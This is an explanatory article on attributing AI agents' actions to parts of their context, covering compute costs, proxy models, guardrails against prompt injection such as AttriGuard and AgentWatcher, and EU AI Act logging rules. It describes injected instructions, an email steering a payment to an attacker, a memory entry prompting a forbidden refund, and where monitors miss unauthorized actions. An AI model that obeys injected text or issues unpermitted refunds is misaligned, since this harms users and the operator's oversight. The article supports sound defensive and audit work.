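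If an action follows a history of 40 components, computing a leave-one-out drop for each one takes 41 contexts: the full one and 40 that each omit one component. Where the agent has to act again, the table assumes ten runs per context, an arbitrary number.

| Score | Work for leave-one-out | What the reviewer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 41 forward passes | Token probabilities for a given text |
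| Context-action similarity | 42 encoder calls | Only the log |
| Output similarity | 410 generations and 411 encoder calls | An agent that still runs |
| Reward for the recorded action | 41 reward-model passes | A trained reward model |
| Reward for regenerated actions | 410 generations and 410 reward-model passes | A trained reward model and an agent that still runs |

A forward pass runs a model once over a text. If the text ends with the recorded action, one pass gives the probabilities of all the action's tokens. Generating a new action is slower because it takes a separate step for each token, especially if the agent writes out its reasoning again first.

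Context-action similarity needs the least compute of the scores because embedding models can be very small and the reviewer can reuse the vectors they produce. If the reviewer embeds each component separately, 41 encoder calls are enough to explain every step of the run, including the final action. Leave-one-out with log-likelihood would need 860 forward passes to do the same.

Most of the expense of using a reward model comes from collecting preference labels and training the model, and both may have to be repeated when the company's policy changes. This expense is spread over all the actions the model later scores, so it matters less to a company that reviews thousands of actions than to one investigating a single incident. Scoring takes 41 passes, or 82 if the reviewer also scores an alternative action to remove the arbitrary offset. A judge that gives ten sampled ratings per context would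 have to write 410 assessments. A judge that reads the policy in its instructions doesn't need to be trained on preference labels, but the reviewer still needs labelled cases to find out how often it is wrong.

### Timings on A³Bench

The average history in A³Bench has about 40 candidate units, so its measurements fit this example well. Liu and colleagues timed four methods on A100 GPUs, with Qwen3.5-2B as the proxy.

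| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds per question | Seconds per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64 | 0 | 9.90 | 0.15 |
| Leave-one-out | 41.2 | 0 | 9.59 | 0.23 |
| Prefix gain | 41.2 | 0 | 6.13 | 0.15 |
| Gradient method | 2 | 1 | 2.11 | – |

Leave-one-out and prefix gain need the same number of passes, but prefix gain took about a third less time, probably because its passes process less text. Each leave-one-out pass covers nearly the whole history, while the average prefix contains only half of it. ContextCite's random subsets are also shorter than the full history, which would explain why its 64 passes took only slightly longer than leave-one-out's 41.

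The gradient method uses a backward pass to compute the score's sensitivity to every input token at once, so the number of passes stays the same however many components there are. It used about 14 times fewer passes than leave-one-out but was only 4.5 times faster, because a backward pass takes longer than a forward one. It was also the fastest method on the other two proxies, at 2.82 seconds on Granite and 2.42 seconds on SmolLM3, though its accuracy relative to leave-one-out depended on the proxy.

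Asking a commercial model to read the log took between 10.5 seconds (GPT-4.1) and 36.9 seconds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) per question. The full ensemble of three proxies took 7.4 seconds, with the proxies running one after another on a single processor. These figures compare waiting times rather than computation, because the commercial models' times depend on the providers' hardware and software.

### Reusing and skipping computation

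AttriBoT, which comes from a different team, combines several ways to make leave-one-out cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token. For a model with $P$ parameters and $n$ components of $L$ tokens each, leave-one-out then takes roughly

$$2PL\,n(n-1)$$

operations. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the work, because there are twice as many passes and each is twice as long.

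Caching removes some of the repetition. In most language models, the internal values computed for a token depend only on the tokens before it. If the reviewer removes component 30, the stored values for the first 29 remain valid, and the model processes only what follows. In theory, this saves about half the work. In practice, it made AttriBoT about 1.6 times faster, and numerical error changed the scores slightly.

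Hierarchical search skips components that are unlikely to matter. The reviewer could divide the 40 components into eight groups of five, remove each group in turn, then test only the ten components in the two groups with the largest drops. This assumes that a group's drop is close to the sum of its members' drops. In HotpotQA, the correlation between a paragraph's drop and the sum of its sentences' drops was 0.97.

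The savings are easier to compare in tokens. The figures below are calculated for components of 200 tokens and an action of 50.

| Method | Tokens to process |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 322,050 |
| Leave-one-out with caching | 166,050 |
| Prefix gain | 166,050 |
| Leave-one-out with hierarchical search | 85,000 |
| Prefix gain with caching | 10,050 |

Prefix gain benefits most from caching because each prefix extends the one before it, so the model can process the history once and score the action after each component. Prefix gain's running time on A³Bench suggests that the test didn't use caching this way, so the method could probably run faster.

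Using a smaller proxy model reduces the compute needed for each pass. On HotpotQA, leave-one-out scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The small model can also shortlist sources for the large one to rescore. Shortlists of ten sources per question from the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of the sources with unusually large leave-one-out drops in the large model.

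With these methods combined, AttriBoT can be more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and computing an attribution can take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. The tests covered question answering, where usually only a few sentences matter. Agents' histories may be harder to shorten safely, because discarding a group can separate a tool result from its call. If two groups contain the same fact, hierarchical search may also discard both.

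### Searching long contexts

*TracLLM* uses a similar search but handles redundancy better. To find the five most important passages, it divides the context into eight groups, estimates a Shapley value for each group and keeps the best five. It then splits those groups in half and repeats the process until each group contains one passage.

With 40 components, the search saves few model calls. If Shapley values are averaged over 20 random orders, it would need between 560 and 760 calls, compared with 800 for estimating the values directly. With 200 components, it would need at most 1,160 calls instead of 4,000, and many of the later ones would cover much shorter texts.

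The tests inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents and measured what share of the five selected passages contained it. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on NarrativeQA, whose documents average about 18,000 words.

| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 464 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.78 | 648 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.93 | 4,280 |
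| TracLLM | 0.96 | 645 |
| Probability given each passage alone | 0.95 | 5.4 |

Leave-one-out was slow and still failed, because removing one copy of the instruction left four others in the context. Scoring the output with only one passage in the context at a time took the least computation. It nearly matched TracLLM, because each copy of the instruction was enough to produce the output, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation, because its passes are short. But when two inserted texts had to work together, it found only 14% of them, compared with 95% for TracLLM. It is a good first screen, provided the reviewer doesn't treat a low score as evidence that a passage had no influence.

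Embedding similarity was also competitive for the computation it needs. On MuSiQue, another of the datasets, comparing each passage with the output gave a precision of 0.72, the same as ContextCite, which took 411 seconds per output. The inserted instruction contained the wrong answer the model then gave, which made it easy to find by similarity.

The scheme by Pan and colleagues also reduces the number of calls. It is based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. The scheme keeps an estimate of each segment's weight and of how uncertain that weight is. For each test, it draws a random weight for every segment from these estimates, includes the segments with positive weights, scores the answer and updates the estimates. It therefore includes segments that seem important often, and still includes uncertain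 ones in some tests.

The bandit saved up to 30% of model calls. On HotpotQA, removing the three segments it ranked highest after 40 calls changed the answer more than removing the three that a Shapley approximation chose after 100. The bandit hardly improved after about 60 calls. With an equal budget of 100 calls, it was only 8% faster than the Shapley approximation, so nearly all the benefit comes from stopping earlier. One drawback is that each of the bandit's choices depends on the previous results, whereas a reviewer with enough hardware can run all 41 leave-one-out passes at once.

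### Access to probabilities

All the likelihood methods need the probability of a text that the reviewer supplies. Commercial interfaces more often give probabilities for the text the model has just generated. These are of limited use because the model may write something else once the context changes, and the probabilities then apply to the new text. Some interfaces also list the most probable alternatives at each position, but this helps only until the new text departs from the supplied one.

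OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response* describes an option to include log-probabilities with the assistant's messages. It lists no equivalent option for input text. The entries for file searches and computer actions also have no field for log-probabilities, although a reviewer is at least as likely to want an explanation for these as for a message.

Access to log-probabilities is more restricted for the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless "reasoning effort" is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Even with a model that supports it, probabilities obtained with reasoning off describe different behaviour if the agent originally acted with reasoning on. The restriction predates GPT-6. A user in the OpenAI developer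 forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that rules out log-probabilities for reasoning models, though the same user obtained some from GPT-5.1.

Token probabilities are easier to get from models with published weights. A reviewer can run these models locally or use one of the commercial hosting services that return the probabilities. Pan and colleagues tested their method on Llama and Qwen models through such services.

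### Sampling the agent's actions

If a reviewer can still run the agent, they can estimate an action's probability by running it repeatedly and counting how often the action occurs. Counting equivalent calls together also avoids log-likelihood's sensitivity to wording.

Large effects take few runs to detect. If removing the memory entry lowers the frequency of refunds from 60% to 2%, ten runs in each context will usually reveal the change. But the reviewer would need about 200 runs per context to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. A full leave-one-out analysis of 40 components would then take about 8,200 runs. Sampling also works badly for rare actions. An action with probability 0.001 will probably not appear in 100 runs, and the logarithm of a zero frequency is undefined.

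TracLLM offers a cheaper substitute for models without accessible probabilities. It generates an output for each altered context and uses the BLEU score to measure how many word sequences that output shares with the original output. This found 90% of the inserted passages with GPT-4o-mini, about the same as the 86% that the probability-based version found with Llama 3.1 8B. The target outputs were short wrong answers, which are easy to recognise by their wording. BLEU would be less suitable for long messages that an agent phrases differently each time.

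### What a proxy can show

A proxy model removes the need for access to the agent, but it might not have acted as the agent did. This may not harm the ranking, since the two Granite models outperformed Qwen3.5-9B on Qwen3.5-9B's own runs. To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues gave each proxy the original request and compared its action with the recorded one. They counted a different tool as no agreement, and scored calls to the same tool by how closely the arguments matched.

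Across five models, including Qwen3.5-9B itself, those that reproduced the agent's action more often did not consistently give better attributions, with either the gradient method or leave-one-out. Even proxies that seldom reproduced the action did better than a random ranking. A reviewer therefore can't choose a proxy just by checking how well it imitates the agent, though five models and one acting model are a small sample.

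AttriBoT found that smaller proxies were less faithful to the large model, but this doesn't necessarily contradict A³Bench's results. AttriBoT compares the proxy's scores with the acting model's own leave-one-out scores, whereas A³Bench compares them with human-reviewed labels. A proxy can match those labels and still be wrong about the acting model.

In the refund case, suppose the acting model's training had made it issue refunds 90% of the time with or without the memory entry. A proxy without that training might raise the refund's probability from 0.02 to 0.60 when the entry appears, giving the entry a gain of 3.40 even though it had no influence on the actual decision. The opposite error could occur if an attacker optimized a string of characters against the acting model. The string might control the agent but have no effect on the proxy, so its gain would be zero.

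The proxy may also lack part of the original context. OpenAI's interface can return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, which another model cannot read, so a proxy would have to score the action without it. This could make the original source easier to find, because the reasoning could no longer receive credit that belongs to the source, but attribution would miss a mistake that began in the reasoning itself.

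A proxy's score is therefore evidence that the record contains information a similar model could use to predict the action. To establish that the acting model used that information, the reviewer needs the acting model itself. Even without access to its probabilities, they can run the agent repeatedly with and without the proxy's top-ranked component and compare how often it takes the same action. At 200 runs per context, this takes 400 runs instead of 8,200.

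## Which score can a safety-critical review rely on?

A reviewer of a serious incident needs to establish what drove the agent's action and whether the user or the governing policy permitted it. A second reviewer with the same record should reach the same findings. None of the scores is enough for all this. Log-likelihood, computed with the acting model and checked by rerunning the agent, is the best evidence of what drove the action. Permission depends on the user's request and the rules in force, and a score can at most help a person find the relevant rule.

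| Score | Evidence of what drove the action? | Evidence of permission? | What a second reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Yes, for the model that computed it | No | The same model, context and attribution scheme |
| Context-action similarity | No | No | The same embedding model and log |
| Output similarity | Yes, if the action changes enough in meaning | No | A working agent and enough runs to average out chance |
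| Reward for the recorded action | No | Some, if the reward model learned the right rules | The same reward model, context and policy |
| Reward for regenerated actions | Only if the influence made the action better or worse | Some, on the same condition | A working agent, the same reward model and enough runs |

Output similarity also needs an exact comparison of tool arguments, because embeddings often miss negations and small edits.

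A successful run doesn't prove that the agent did what the user permitted. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, ran agents 420 times on 14 tasks and checked separately whether the task succeeded and whether the agent produced the effect the user had authorized. The two checks disagreed in 18 runs, and in 13 of these the task succeeded but the authorized effect was missing.

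### The same payment with a different source

The main experiment by Ahad and colleagues tests whether a measure of influence can also serve as a measure of permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice. In one version, the request includes Alice's account number. In the other, the agent gets the same number from a legitimate banking tool. The user authorized the same payment both times, so a measure of permission should be the same in both versions.

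They built 24 such cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. Only the source of one required value differed between the two versions. The signal they tested comes from CausalArmor, a guardrail that compares the influence of the user's request with that of untrusted text. CausalArmor's code was not available, so they rebuilt the signal from its published description. It is the difference between two leave-one-out drops, adjusted for length:

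$$m = \ell_{\text{user}} - \ell_{\text{tool}}.$$

A low margin $m$ means the action depends more on the tool result than on the user's request, which the guardrail treats as a sign of an attack. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B each scored every case.

| Measurement | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that moved toward "attack" when the source changed | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Mean change in the user's support | −0.43 | −0.53 |
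| Mean change in the tool's support | +0.75 | +0.48 |
| Mean change in the margin | −1.18 | −1.01 |

With Llama's average changes, a payment that started with a margin of 0.80 would end at −0.38. A guardrail with a threshold of zero would allow the first version and flag the second. At this threshold, changing the source changed the decision in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, always from "allow" to "flag".

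Ahad and colleagues also tested a real violation by changing the action itself, for example from paying Alice to paying Mallory. The margin for the unauthorized action averaged 0.53 lower with Llama and 0.46 lower with Gemma than the margin for the authorized action that relied on a tool. The margin therefore contains some information about attacks, but the harmless change of source had moved it about twice as far on average.

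This comparison was less consistent across individual cases. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma. The size of the effect also depends partly on the signal's design, because moving the account number lowers the user's support and raises the tool's, and both changes push the margin in the same direction. The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Nearly all of the shift came from the value that had changed source (99.7% with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma), as one would expect from a good measure of influence, but such a measure is not a test of authorization.

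The researchers constructed the cases and supplied the actions instead of letting an agent choose them, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The problem does occur in ordinary tasks, though. Across 29 consequential decisions in harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request had more influence than the tools in 75.0% of decisions where the user had supplied the required value, but in only 16.7% of those where the agent had to look it up. Runs by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed differences in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. In a separate check, the rebuilt guardrail intervened in 18 of 26 harmless decisions.

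### No threshold separates the two

Ahad and colleagues checked whether a different threshold would solve the problem. They tried every threshold that could change the results on their data and compared how many authorized and unauthorized actions each one flagged.

| Scorer and threshold | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, threshold of zero | 62.5% | 75.0% |
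| Llama, no false alarms | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma, threshold of zero | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma, no false alarms | 0% | 37.5% |

At a threshold of zero, a flag is weak evidence, because the guardrail is only 1.2 times as likely to flag an unauthorized action as an authorized one with Llama, and 1.3 times with Gemma. When the threshold is set to give no false alarms, a flag is much stronger evidence, but the guardrail misses 75.0% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. These results may be optimistic, because the researchers found the thresholds on the same cases they used to measure accuracy, and new cases could well produce some false alarms.

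Intermediate thresholds catch more violations, but the decision still depends on where a value came from. At any threshold that flagged between 20% and 80% of the harmless versions, moving the value changed the decision in at least 14 of the 24 cases with Llama and at least 15 with Gemma.

### Information and instructions

A tool result can contain information the agent needs or instructions for it to follow. Leave-one-out removes the whole result, so it can give a directory entry with Alice's account number as much credit as an email instructing the agent to pay Mallory. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that would separate these cases. A tool call is intent-supported if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened so far, and observation-driven if it requires more influence from untrusted tool results than the task warrants.

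This definition lets a user leave part of a decision to a document. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a webpage and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page determines which of the two gets the email, but an email to Carol would require influence that the user never authorized.

He and colleagues express the idea as a difference in log-probability, which they call the control effect of the observations on a tool call $c$:

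$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c \mid H) - \log p(c \mid H^{(0)}).$$

Here $H$ is the agent's history, and $H^{(0)}$ is the same history with tool results that still inform the agent but no longer steer its actions. The score is still log-likelihood, but the method of removal changes, as this example with invented probabilities shows.

| Action and the text behind it | Original history | Steering removed | Text deleted | Control effect | Leave-one-out drop |
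|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Alice, using a directory entry | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.55 |
| Pay Mallory, because of an email | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The leave-one-out drops are almost the same, whereas the control effect is large only for the payment to Mallory.

The hard part is constructing $H^{(0)}$, which He et al. approximate by having a language model rewrite the tool results. The model turns structured data into plain sentences, rewrites commands as reports of what the text states, and weakens any reasons the text gives for acting. The agent then chooses its next action again, with its earlier actions unchanged. If it makes an equivalent call, the guardrail allows it. This test needs no token probabilities, so it works with commercial models.

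The test might not catch the refund in Qian and colleagues' example, even if it covered memory as well as tool results. The memory entry contains no command, only a record that refunds earned high ratings. A faithful rewrite would keep that fact, and the agent would probably issue the refund again. By the definition, the refund still goes beyond what a request for a delivery update warrants. The test was designed to detect malicious instructions, but harmless-looking facts can also cause an agent to take unwarranted actions.

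The distinction also fails if a user delegates the whole decision, for example by asking an agent to complete the to-do list in a file. Anyone who can edit the file can then choose the agent's actions without overriding the user's request. AttriGuard (He et al.) excludes such cases from its scope, but a reviewer would have to consider them and ask whether the user was entitled to delegate that much.

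### Influence and permission side by side

AttriGuard's definition combines influence and permission in one label, because someone has to decide how much influence a task warrants. A reviewer could instead report them separately. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The action was permitted | The action was not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **The component had a strong influence** | A banking tool supplies Alice's account number, and the agent pays her as the user asked | A memory of a well-rated refund leads the agent to issue a refund that the policy forbids |
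| **The component had little influence** | A malicious email asks for money, but the agent ignores it and pays Alice as the user asked | The agent issues a forbidden refund whether or not the memory entry is in its context |

Each combination calls for a different response. The payment that relied on the banking tool needs no correction, even though a guardrail based on influence might have stopped it. To prevent more refunds like the one the memory entry caused, the company could delete the entry or change how the agent uses ratings. If the agent would have issued the refund without the entry, deleting it would not help, and the reviewer would need to look for another cause, such as the agent's training or a second entry with the same information. The company should record the ignored email as an attempted attack.

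Combining the scores into a single number would hide these differences. Suppose a reviewer subtracts an action's reward from a component's log-likelihood gain, intending a high result to indicate strong influence on a bad action. A proper payment with a gain of 5.0 and a reward of 3.0 would score 2.0, and so would a forbidden refund with a gain of 0.5 and a reward of −1.5. Changing the weights would separate these two examples but produce ties elsewhere. Separate findings are also easier to check, since another reviewer can rerun the agent to test the influence and read the policy to check whether the action was allowed.

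One objection is that whether an action is permitted can depend on what influenced it. A bank might allow its agent to use account numbers from a verified directory but not from emails. One payment to an account could then be permitted and another to the same account forbidden, so the reviewer would need to know which source the agent had used. Ahad and colleagues avoid this problem by making the tool legitimate in every matched case. In a real review, reviewers should state in the finding on permission whether the rule restricts the source as well as the action.

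Another objection is that separate scores only postpone the problem of combining them, since somebody eventually has to decide whether to allow the action. This is serious for a guardrail, which must decide before the payment goes through. It matters less in an incident review, where a person has time to consider both findings. Printing a reward next to a log-likelihood could also suggest that the two are equally reliable. A reviewer can reduce that risk by stating in words whether the action was permitted, citing the rule that supports the finding, and using the reward only as a lead to investigate.

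### A trained judge as a witness

Reviewers have reason to be cautious about relying on a reward model, or on a language model acting as a judge, for the finding on permission, because both make many errors. In CUARewardBench, the best accuracy on single steps was 67.9%. A test of a related system by Ahad and colleagues suggests that accuracy may also depend heavily on the situation.

AgentWatcher is a monitor that applies written rules to the text that influenced an action. It was tested on the same 24 cases, with external text that either agreed or conflicted with the user's request.

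| External text | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 4 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Conflicts with the user | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

When the text agreed with the user, a flag was 5.25 times as likely for an unauthorized action as for an authorized one. If half of the actions under review were unauthorized, a flagged action would have an 84% chance of being unauthorized. If only one in 100 were unauthorized, the chance would be about 5%. A flag can therefore be useful in an incident review but nearly worthless in a routine search of all an agent's actions.

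When the text conflicted with the user, a flag provided no information about authorization. Flagging every conflict may be a sensible precaution for a guardrail, but it can keep agents from completing their tasks. In a separate test, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but agents' task completion rate also fell, from 60% to 28%. Incident reviewers are often investigating because of conflicting text, so a judge that behaved this way would fail when they most needed it. AgentWatcher is only one monitor, and Ahad and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that this kind of reasoning cannot represent authority.

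The errors are harder to detect when the scorer is opaque. A reward model that returns one number gives no reason for it. A judge can write an explanation, but the explanation may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict. He and colleagues raise a similar concern about asking an agent to explain its own actions, because an agent under an attacker's influence can produce a false justification. They also point out that an attacker can make an action look like a necessary step in the user's task. A judge that reads the attacker's text might be misled in the same way.

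The models that compute log-likelihoods are just as opaque. But a claim about influence concerns what the agent would have done in a different context, so a reviewer can often test it by running the agent again in that context. Experiments on the agent can't establish what a company's policy permits, so if the policy is ambiguous, the people responsible for it have to decide what it means.

A judge could still be useful if it had to identify the rule behind its verdict. For the refund, it might quote a clause requiring a manager's approval. The reviewer could then confirm that the clause exists, that it applies to this kind of refund and that the record contains no approval. The finding would depend on the clause and the record, so it would matter much less that the reviewer can't see how the judge reached it. A verdict of no violation would be harder to check, because the judge might have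 overlooked the relevant clause.

Restricting what the judge reads may also help. When AttriGuard finds a matching tool but different arguments, it uses a judge to check whether the call is consistent with the user's task. The judge receives the task, the proposed call and the alternatives from the rewritten history, but not the rest of the conversation. In preliminary tests, adding more context did not reliably improve the results. A judge of the refund would also need the company's policy, but it might not need the customer's emails.

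### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who use the same model on the same text should get nearly identical log-likelihoods, apart from small numerical differences between computers. If they use different proxy models, they may agree on the direction of an effect but not on its size. In the experiment by Ahad and colleagues, every harmless shift had the same direction with Llama and Gemma. But of the four types of action, adding a user to Slack had the largest average shift with Llama (−1.49) and the smallest with Gemma (−0.70). The same threshold also flagged different proportions of the actions with each model. A review procedure should therefore specify the proxy, the scheme and any threshold before anyone sees the results.

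Consistent results from repeated runs can also be misleading. Ahad and colleagues took 26 recorded decisions, restored the history just before each one, and had each of three models choose the action again five times. The new action had the same immediate effect as the original in 38.5% of attempts with Llama, 26.9% with Gemma and 42.3% with Qwen. Judging by these totals, the five attempts at each decision nearly always gave the same result. A reviewer could therefore get consistent answers while studying an action that the original agent didn't take.

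Checking whether the task succeeded would not always reveal the difference. For each new action, the researchers replayed the rest of the original run and tested whether the task succeeded. In 23 of the 78 combinations of model and decision, the task usually succeeded even though the new action had a different immediate effect. The model had called the intended tool in 22 of those 23. A reviewer who reruns an agent should therefore compare the arguments and immediate effects, as well as the tool's name and the final outcome.

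### Logs and human oversight in EU law

A second reviewer can repeat an attribution only if the record preserves the agent's context. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its release.

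*Article 12* lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't expressly require the full context of each action, the model version or token probabilities. A log of tool calls and timestamps could show that an agent issued a refund but omit the memory entry that prompted it.

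*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even logs with inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective oversight. For example, a log might record that a manager approved a refund but not what the manager saw before approving it. Attribution to the agent's context would not reveal this either, because the manager's screen was never part of that context.

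The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provision on interpretation mentions the tools and methods available, which could include attribution, but it doesn't require any particular score. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This is the closest these two articles come to requiring that a second reviewer reach the same finding.

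None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator could treat the articles as guidance.

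Article 14 also requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. People who read attributions could have the same bias. Liu and colleagues write in the ethics statement of their A³Bench paper that attributions should support human judgement in consequential decisions, not replace it. They add that the chains of evidence their method recovers do not assign responsibility to individuals. Reviewers could guard against automation bias by reading the record and writing down a provisional cause before they see the ranking. If the ranking then changes their minds, they can explain which evidence they had missed.
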